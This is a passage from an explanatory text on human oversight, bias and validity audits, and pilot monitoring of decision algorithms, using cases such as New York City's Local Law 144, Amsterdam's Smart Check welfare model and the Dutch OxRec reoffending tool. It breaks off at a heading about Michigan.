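Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He raised two general objections to relying on it. First, people can't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the policies rely on them to do. Second, by presenting human oversight as a safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and leave front-line staff to take the blame for failures.

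Like Wang and colleagues, Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before putting an algorithm into use, the agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives would then review that case. Dane County ran the right kind of experiment to produce such evidence, but adopted the score before it had the results. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, and Green's objection applies to any such requirement that a deployer can meet by appointing a reviewer without testing what the reviewer achieves.

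Human review can sometimes work, although the evidence supports most of the criticism of it. Judges in Dane County avoided much of the needless bail that the PSA recommended, and a few of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues improved on their algorithm. These judges had information the tools lacked, time to consider it, and the authority to act on it. A detective with a facial recognition match and a still from the same video had the authority but no independent information. A recruiter approving hundreds of rankings a day may have neither the information nor the time.

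Training can't replace these things, but it can help a reviewer who has them by explaining which errors the tool tends to make and which facts it isn't given. It can also make matters worse, as when a Dutch probation service taught its staff to distrust their own judgement. Cost is another difficulty, because a reviewer who investigates each case properly may take about as long as one who works without the software. A deployer that has already budgeted for the staff savings therefore has a strong reason to keep the review short.

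### Signs that review is nominal

An override rate close to zero is the easiest warning sign to measure. In the first example, the lender's flags were right 40% of the time. If its loan officers overturn only 1% of flags, they leave nearly all of the mistakes in place. A low override rate may be justified if the tool is very accurate, so the deployer should compare the rate with the tool's known error rate.

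A high override rate is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are catching the tool's mistakes. Kentucky's judges overruled the default in most cases, and according to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Overrides help only when they fall on cases the tool got wrong. A deployer can test this by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. If reviewers reverse 5% of sound recommendations and 6% of faulty ones, they can barely tell the two apart.

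Records can also suggest that reviewers aren't forming their own views. A reviewer who closes 200 cases in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, on average, and written reasons may repeat the software's wording. Another sign is a screen that shows the recommendation before the evidence, or a procedure that requires a manager's approval only for disagreeing with the software.

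## Auditing for bias and for validity

A deployer can count its own overrides, but rejected applicants and regulators need evidence from someone with less at stake. An audit examines a system against a stated standard. A useful one specifies which version of the tool it covers, for which job, with which threshold and on which people. A bias audit measures whether results differ between groups, while a validity audit tests whether the score predicts what the deployer wants to know. Each requires different data, and not every auditor can get it:

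| Auditor | What it can usually examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data and scores | Has a product to sell, and may never learn how the people hired performed |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the client agrees to share | The client pays and sets the scope |
| Regulator | Records it can legally demand | May lack staff or expertise |
| Outside researcher | Replies to test applications, or data a company volunteers | The company can refuse |

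*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an exception to the last row. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, supplied by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company's contract with the researchers gave it no power to edit or veto their work. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation every time, a higher share than independent decisions would have produced. An audit of a single employer can't detect this because it doesn't include people's applications to other employers.

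### The four-fifths rule

Most bias audits in hiring report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 120 of 600 men and 60 of 400 women advance. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

The gap could still be chance. The usual check uses the overall selection rate, here 180 out of 1,000 or 0.18, to calculate

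*z* = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 2.02.

By the usual 5% standard, a gap is statistically significant if *z* exceeds 1.96, so this one is barely significant. If 10 of 50 men and 3 of 20 women advance instead, the ratio is again 0.75, but *z* is only 0.49. One more successful woman would make the rates equal.

A large employer can pass the four-fifths rule even when the gap between groups is statistically significant. If 20% of 20,000 men and 19% of 20,000 women advance, the gap is significant, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. The rule also works badly when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of men and 90% of women advance, the ratio is 0.92, although the tool rejects women five times as often. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely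 a rule of thumb".

### How pooling hides a gap

A vendor can get a bigger sample by combining data from several employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 0.92 |

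Employer A's gap is too large to be chance (*z* = 4.1), but in the pooled data the ratio passes easily and the gap isn't statistically significant. Employer A could publish the pooled figure and look fine. Pooling can also create a gap that neither employer has, if women mostly apply to the more selective one.

Across all positions, pymetrics' software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the company's own researchers had earlier found nothing in pooled data that would prompt scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. With so many tests, some positions will fail by chance, but 82 still failed after a correction for this. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those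 positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants there as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward.

Testing each position separately is often unreliable because many vacancies attract too few applicants. An auditor can combine data from similar jobs at the same employer, or from several years of hiring for one job, and report the separate figures next to the total.

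Pymetrics had also funded an audit by external researchers, who inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true because the audit checked whether the developer had applied its safeguard, while the later study measured what happened to real applicants, who may differ from the people in the developer's data. An employer that had read only the audit would have learned little about outcomes in its own hiring.

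### New York City's experiment

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law doesn't require the ratios to reach 0.8 or any other level.

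The biggest weakness of New York City's AI hiring law is its definition of a covered tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then skip the audit. Yet those recruiters may still follow the software's recommendations, as the volunteers in the University of Washington experiment did.

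In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). An employer without a report may have no AI hiring tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the low count doesn't measure how many employers disobey.

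Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright's smaller sample, 96% of ratios were above 0.8, but each report contained about 30 ratios, so many reports can include a low ratio even when few ratios are low overall.

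Many of the reports contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses. A candidate reading Pfizer's report couldn't tell how many of the people in it had applied to Pfizer. Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data. One auditor gave fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator, which would not measure the tool's effect on anyone.

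For tools that give scores, the law's measure is the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever threshold the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio of women's share to men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.43.

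### Weak enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. In one case, the city told the caller to complain to the employer.

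Those 32 companies had all published audits, so the review is strong evidence that the department missed faults in published audits, but it can't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, reports that the department accepted ten of 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCI sells these audits and produced the HireVue reports above. The department declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, so an employer that quietly exempts itself still faces little risk of enforcement.

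That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the definition in Local Law 144.

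Federal policy has moved the other way. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workforces (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the federal report used to collect those data, so New York City may now have to define its own. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

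### Passing an audit without predicting anything

A tool that chose applicants at random would pass a name-swap test, and it would also pass a bias audit with a large enough sample. A developer can improve a poor impact ratio by adding random noise to the scores, which brings the groups' selection rates closer together but makes the tool worse at identifying good applicants.

Vendors publish many bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that have published an independent validity audit. The Uniform Guidelines help to explain this difference. The National Law Review describes them as a framework for showing that a selection procedure with an adverse impact is related to the job. An employer whose tool shows no adverse impact therefore has little legal reason to prove that it works. Narayanan argues that a useless tool does harm even if it treats every group alike, because it demeans people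 to make their prospects depend on performing for a machine. This harm falls mostly on applicants for lower-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs.

Pymetrics trained each of its hiring models to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role from random people in its database. An applicant's score therefore measures how similar their game play is to that of current staff, not how well they would do the job. The employer would still have to show that people who play like current staff do the job better.

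A good validity study starts by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on the score, such as sales, error rates or ratings by managers who haven't seen it. The employer then scores all applicants, hides the scores from its recruiters, and hires as it otherwise would. Suppose it hires 400 people this way and checks on them after a year:

| | Doing well | Not doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of scores | 120 (60%) | 80 |
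| Lower half of scores | 96 (48%) | 104 |

The difference is statistically significant, with a *z* of 2.4, so the score has some predictive value. Hiring only from the upper half would raise the share of good hires from 54% to 60%. The employer can weigh that gain against the tool's price and against the gain from a cheaper method, such as a short work sample. The employer should also check that the score predicts good hires within each group.

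Hiding the scores is essential because an employer that hired only high scorers would have no low scorers to compare them with, which is the selective labels problem again. Testing current staff is quicker, but they have already passed the employer's selection process and have less reason than applicants to try hard. Few employers hire 400 people a year for one job, so the vendor may have to pool results from several. Pooling is more defensible here if the jobs are the same, but the vendor should still check whether the results differ between employers.

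### Finding out who belongs to which group

A bias audit also requires data on each applicant's race, sex or other protected trait, which deployers often don't have. In New York, 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and pymetrics had no record of race for 60% of its applicants.

Missing data can reverse a result. Suppose 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants advance, giving an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 90 / 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 100 were Black and advanced, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of range for the New York audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely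 to belong to a single group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a test with a fixed pass mark.

The most direct solution is to ask applicants for the private information an audit needs. The law professor Chris Chambers Goodman (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, argues that applicants must disclose this information and let employers keep it, because otherwise nobody can audit the outcomes. Applicants may reasonably fear that an employer will use it against them. An employer can reduce that risk by storing the answers where neither recruiters nor the model can access them, and letting only the auditor match them to the results. Some people will still decline to answer, and they may differ from those who agree.

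The alternative is to infer the trait, as lenders do when they estimate race from surname and address. This covers nearly everyone and requires no questions, but its mistakes tend to hide gaps. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. Of the people the auditor labels Black, 80% are Black and 20% are white. Of those labelled white, 95% are white and 5% are Black. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to who advances, the measured rates are

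- labelled Black: 0.80 × 38% + 0.20 × 50% = 40.4%
- labelled white: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 38% = 49.4%

The measured ratio is 0.82, so a tool that should have failed passes. Inference from names and addresses is good enough to detect a large gap in old records, but an employer with a result close to 0.8 needs applicants' own answers. It is also little help with traits such as disability. Inferring someone's ethnicity without asking is intrusive, particularly if the guess stays on file.

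European data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnicity and health, which has made some developers and deployers unsure whether they may test for bias at all. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process such data to test for bias. A 2026 amendment, now in force, extends that permission to AI systems and models more widely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An organisation may process the data only when strictly necessary, and must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would do. It must also replace names with codes, restrict access and onward sharing, and delete the data promptly. The amendment does not require bias testing, and delays the Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027.

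## Piloting a system and monitoring it in use

An audit covers one version of a tool on one set of people. A deployer also needs to know how the tool behaves on new applicants and with the deployer's own software and staff. It can find out by running a pilot, a limited trial before full use, and then monitoring the tool for as long as it stays in use.

Two Dutch cases show what piloting and monitoring can catch and what can happen without them. Amsterdam piloted a model for screening welfare applications in 2023 and dropped it the same year. Welfare screening resembles lending in that the model scores an application form, and it resembles criminal justice in that a flag can lead to an official investigation. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending score for about seven years before inspectors found that its software had been wrong from the start.

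### A careful attempt in Amsterdam

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on interviews and city documents. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, have a larger share of them be justified, and avoid any bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

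The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by investigative journalists, points out two problems with these records. The model was trained to predict whether staff had considered a case "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation, so it could learn the staff's prejudices. The records were also unrepresentative, since over half carried that label, while in practice caseworkers flagged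 only about 7% of people on welfare.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the city should end the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

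### Finding and correcting a bias

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to test a model, although reviewing only flagged applications can't reveal how many problems the model misses.

The first version was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for it:

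| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Predictive value | 66.67% | 60.40% |

The city judged fairness by the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly between groups. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by this measure, and 70% more likely by the false positive rate.

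Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had applications that didn't need investigating. The model could therefore wrongly flag a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group, which lowered that group's false positive share. The rate would matter more to a non-Dutch applicant whose application didn't need investigating.

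The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few deployers do, and found roughly the opposite bias. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, a method some lenders also use. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

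Other gaps grew, both in predictive values and in the false positive rates of full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents. A model can still improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the impossibility results when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, worried that a model that treats nationalities equally on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases are harder to detect the more finely a city divides its applicants.

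### What the pilot found

During the pilot the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer then investigated it, and a third employee made the decision.

The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as the ones caseworkers used to flag. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on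 the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations. Because over half of the training cases deserved investigation, the model gave ordinary applicants scores that were too high. Suppose the true share was 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and the two groups were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Among new applicants, the odds for the same score are

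1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096,

which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only applicants with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so these figures are rough, but they show how far off a threshold can be when the training cases are unusual.

Raising the threshold might also have made a larger share of the flags correct, if higher scores did indicate worse applications, but it would not have removed the bias. Suppose the model wrongly flags 120 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 90 of 1,000 non-Dutch ones, and a higher threshold cuts these numbers to 40 and 30. Far fewer people would face a needless investigation, but a Dutch applicant would still be a third more likely to face one than a non-Dutch applicant. The city could have equalised the rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but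 that would have meant openly treating people differently because of their nationality.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The reweighting corrected a pattern in old cases, and the new applicants may have differed from the people in those cases. Chance may also explain some of the change. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women. That gap is not statistically significant (*z* = 1.4). If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the gap would be significant (*z* = 2.1). To have a good chance of detecting the smaller gap, the city would have needed more than 6,000 applicants.

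The pilot also lacked a control group. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants, though the Pulitzer Center account describes a person also reviewing each application. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have produced a fair comparison at little extra cost.

### Different lessons from one failure

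Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. De Zwart thought the idea was wrong from the start, because the city was using data on people's past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that welfare recipients had more pressing problems, such as the cost of living and the constant need to document changes in their lives.

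The councillor Elisabeth IJmker objected that the many protocols had obscured political questions that a checklist can't answer, such as when profiling is justified. She also asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the project, told reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

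Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was less comfortable with stopping the pilot, which meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

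Berkers and Chen are right that the old process needed correcting too. But the city had good reason to stop the pilot even without the evidence of bias, because the model increased the number of investigations and was no better than the old process at choosing whom to investigate. With more time, the city might have fixed the threshold, but continuing the pilot would also have exposed more applicants to needless investigations. The city could have done much of the work of fixing the threshold on past applications, as it had before the pilot.

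The city deserves credit for publishing so much. It ran the journalists' tests on its own data and sent back the totals, so outsiders could check the model without seeing anyone's file. But it couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. In its register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists the system as "out of use" but still says that the model can assess applications better than staff.

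### The reoffending score with swapped formulas

Dutch prosecutors and courts ask the probation service for advice about suspects and convicted people. A probation officer investigates the person's circumstances, estimates the risk of reoffending and recommends conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. Since 2018 officers have also had to use OxRec, a tool that researchers at the University of Oxford developed from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. It uses 13 answers about matters such as age, drug use, income and neighbourhood to estimate the chance that someone will commit any offence, or a violent one, within one or two years. For any offence within two years, a chance below 30% counts as low risk and 50% or more as high.

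Officers used OxRec about 44,000 times a year. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch justice inspectorate published in February 2026, describes what inspectors found when they read the program code. The software had three faults, all present since 2018:

- It used the prisoners' formula for people who were not in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. This made prisoners' scores too low and other people's too high.
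- It treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as a non-prisoner.
- For the risk of any new offence, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users' scores were too low.

The first two faults cancelled out for people with short prison terms. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but the swap meant it then applied the correct formula, the one for prisoners. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula, so a deployer needs to repeat all its tests after every repair.

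The wrong drug weight would have been almost impossible to notice in daily use. In a model of this type, it lowers a 40% risk to about 38%. An officer would have no reason to question that figure, but comparing the model with the published formula would reveal the error immediately.

The tool also fitted its new setting poorly. The original model included severe mental illness, but the Dutch validation had no data on it, so the software treated everyone as not having it. The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently, for example by counting volunteering and looking after one's children as having a job. Even with the correct formulas, OxRec had an AUC of 0.68 in a Dutch validation study of 15,401 people, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

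### How wrong were the scores?

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) says that OxRec assessed risk incorrectly in about a quarter of cases. The full report gives lower figures. OxRec chose the wrong risk category 21% of the time for any new offence, usually one that was too low, and 6% of the time for violent offences.

These percentages come from a simulation in which the inspectors calculated the intended and actual scores for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. Rare combinations counted as much as common ones, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

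Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, replied in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the errors came from the local software and that the original developers had not been involved in it. He thought the inspectorate had overstated the effect. In his own simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. He added that at most 3% of comparable groups have a severe mental illness, so leaving that factor out should make little difference.

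Fazel is right about where the software errors arose, but his average is less reassuring, because large errors in opposite directions can average out to a small one. In the inspectors' simulation, the predictions for any new offence were too low in 75% of cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2, which averages out to about two points too low overall. For violent offences, the inspectors found typical errors of around one point. Small errors can also change someone's category, since 49% is medium risk and 50% is high. Even if few people have psychosis, leaving it out affects the scores of nearly everyone who has it.

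Fazel also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because researchers had adapted it for the Netherlands. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid agrees that they adjusted it, but explains that they lowered everyone's predicted risk to match the Dutch average and kept the Swedish weight for each input. This corrects the overall level of risk but can't correct the weight of an input that matters more or less in the Netherlands than in Sweden.

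The effect of the faulty OxRec scores on sentences is unknown. *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) records the government telling a member of parliament that it knew of no one who had demonstrably received a heavier sentence because of them. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the government also says it can't reconstruct how officers would have judged each person with a correct score. Inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned OxRec, and all of them cited its prediction for any new offence, which the faults affected most.

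The inspectorate says the probation service could have retrained OxRec on the data it has collected since 2018. If those data include officers' answers, the service may still be able to rescore them with the correct formulas and count how many real people in the data were in the wrong category.

### Why nobody noticed

The probation service had too few software tests to catch the faults, and it never repeated the validation done before launch. Nobody had overall responsibility for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, and their directors took the decisions. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood input could lead to ethnic profiling. The service judged that there was no discrimination, but did not measure it. It said that the input changed scores by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, it is hard to explain why the tool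 needed the input.

Probation officers were supposed to compare the OxRec score with their own judgement, but the service encouraged them to trust the score. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as flipping a coin. It also suggested that officers who disagreed with the score could check whether it was only a point or two from the next category, and adjust their judgement accordingly. The software displayed the score immediately before asking for the officer's final assessment, and it didn't show how much each answer had contributed to the score.

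Officers' assessments matched OxRec's category 78% of the time, though officers may have reached many of these independently rather than by copying the tool. Yet in tens of thousands of reviews a year, they did not discover that two formulas had been swapped. An officer sees one person at a time and seldom learns whether that person reoffends, so officers can't notice an error of five percentage points.

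### Seven months to stop

Inspectors told the probation service about their first findings in July 2025. According to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between July and February, including some uses after the formulas were corrected.

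In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the government attributes the delay to the suspension's effect on many officers' daily work and the time the service needed to agree on new procedures. This is plausible, but it means the service had no substitute ready for a tool it used in every advisory case. Officers now rely on their own structured assessment, with checks such as a review by a colleague.

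The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. The service is also investigating whether the neighbourhood and income inputs discriminate. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed four days after the suspension, the tool is "in development" and the service is repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

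### Testing the installed software

Both cases suggest practical steps for other deployers, the easiest of which is to test the installed software on inputs with known answers. Someone who didn't write the program uses the developer's published formula to calculate the scores of perhaps 50 fictitious people, by hand or in a spreadsheet, then enters the same people into the live system. The set should include every possible answer to every question, and people just above and below each threshold. For a fixed formula such as OxRec's, the results should match exactly, apart from rounding. Testing one fictitious prisoner and one non-prisoner would have been enough to expose the swap.

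The deployer should run this test before launch and after every change to the software. If the developer keeps the formula secret, the deployer can ask for a set of test cases with the correct scores. Matching scores show only that the software does what the developer intended. For example, the inspectors found no software faults in three other tools that the probation service uses for sex offences, but the service could not show that two of them had ever been validated on Dutch offenders.

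### Tracking outcomes and gaps

Once a tool is in use, its deployer can compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose OxRec gives 1,000 prisoners an average risk of 35%, and 400 of them reoffend. At the usual 5% significance level, chance could explain a difference of up to about three percentage points either way, so this five-point difference is a clear warning. OxRec makes one-year predictions and officers use it thousands of times a month, so the probation service could have begun this check in 2019.

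It would have needed separate figures for prisoners and non-prisoners, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. The results also need careful interpretation, because if a high score leads to treatment that works, fewer people will reoffend than the tool predicted, even if its prediction was sound.

Some warning signs appear much sooner than reoffending or loan defaults. The share of people flagged is available on the first day, and in Amsterdam it would have revealed the threshold problem quickly. A lender can watch for missed first payments. A deployer can also have staff review a small random sample of the people a model didn't flag, to learn about the cases it misses. In welfare, staff should do this by checking paperwork, since home visits would impose the burden Amsterdam wanted to reduce.

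Frequent checks produce false alarms. If no gap between groups exists, a deployer that tests for one every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold from a *z* of 1.96 to about 2.9 reduces that chance to roughly 5%, but real gaps then take longer to detect. A reasonable compromise is to investigate when *z* passes 1.96 and stop using the system when it passes 2.9.

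### Deciding in advance when to stop

Amsterdam had two clear criteria for its pilot, fairness and better detection, but the people involved still disagreed about whether the results justified ending the project. Numerical limits, agreed before the first application arrives, leave less room for that argument. For a model like Smart Check, they might look like this:

| Check | When | Limit | Action |
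|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software against known cases | Before launch and after every change | Any difference beyond rounding | Don't use the model until it is fixed |
| Share of applicants flagged | Weekly | 1.5 times the expected share | Pause and reset the threshold |
| Share of flags that are correct | Monthly | Clearly below the caseworkers' share | Stop |
| Wrong flags in each group | Monthly | One group's rate 25% higher, and *z* above 2.9 | Stop and look for the cause |
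| Predictions against outcomes, by group | Yearly | Five percentage points apart | Stop until the model is corrected |

These limits are only examples, and the people affected should have a say in setting them. A court should tolerate less error than a city deciding whose paperwork to check twice. The limits also determine how large a pilot must be. A deployer that wants to detect a 25% difference between groups has to calculate beforehand how many applicants that requires. A small pilot that finds no significant gap is weak evidence that the model is fair.

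Someone also needs the power to stop the system, and staff should know that person's name. It shouldn't be the project manager, who has good reason to hope the next version will work. In Amsterdam the manager wanted another year, but a politician with authority over the department ended the pilot. The probation service had three sets of directors and no single person in charge of the tool.

The power to stop a system is of little use if the organisation can't work without it. A deployer can prepare by continuing to handle a random 5% or 10% of cases the old way, which keeps staff in practice and provides a current comparison group. It should apply the same checks to those cases, because the people who take over when a model stops may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

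## Giving reasons and correcting wrong decisions

Monitoring can reveal that a system wrongly flags 5% of people, but not which people. Often only the person affected knows, for example, that a missed payment on her file belongs to someone else with the same name. A more accurate system makes fewer such mistakes, but a lender that decides 99% of a million applications correctly still gets 10,000 wrong.

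To get a wrong decision corrected, a person has to learn of it, get a reason specific enough to dispute, see the data behind it, and reach someone who can change it before the mistake does serious damage. People drop out at every stage. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If 80% read the notice, half of those readers can tell from the reason that something is wrong, half of that group appeals, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the decisions appealed, only 160 people get the right decision. A perfect reviewer would raise that to 200, while reasons that let every reader spot the error would raise it to 320, even with the original reviewer.

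### How Michigan accused people of fraud

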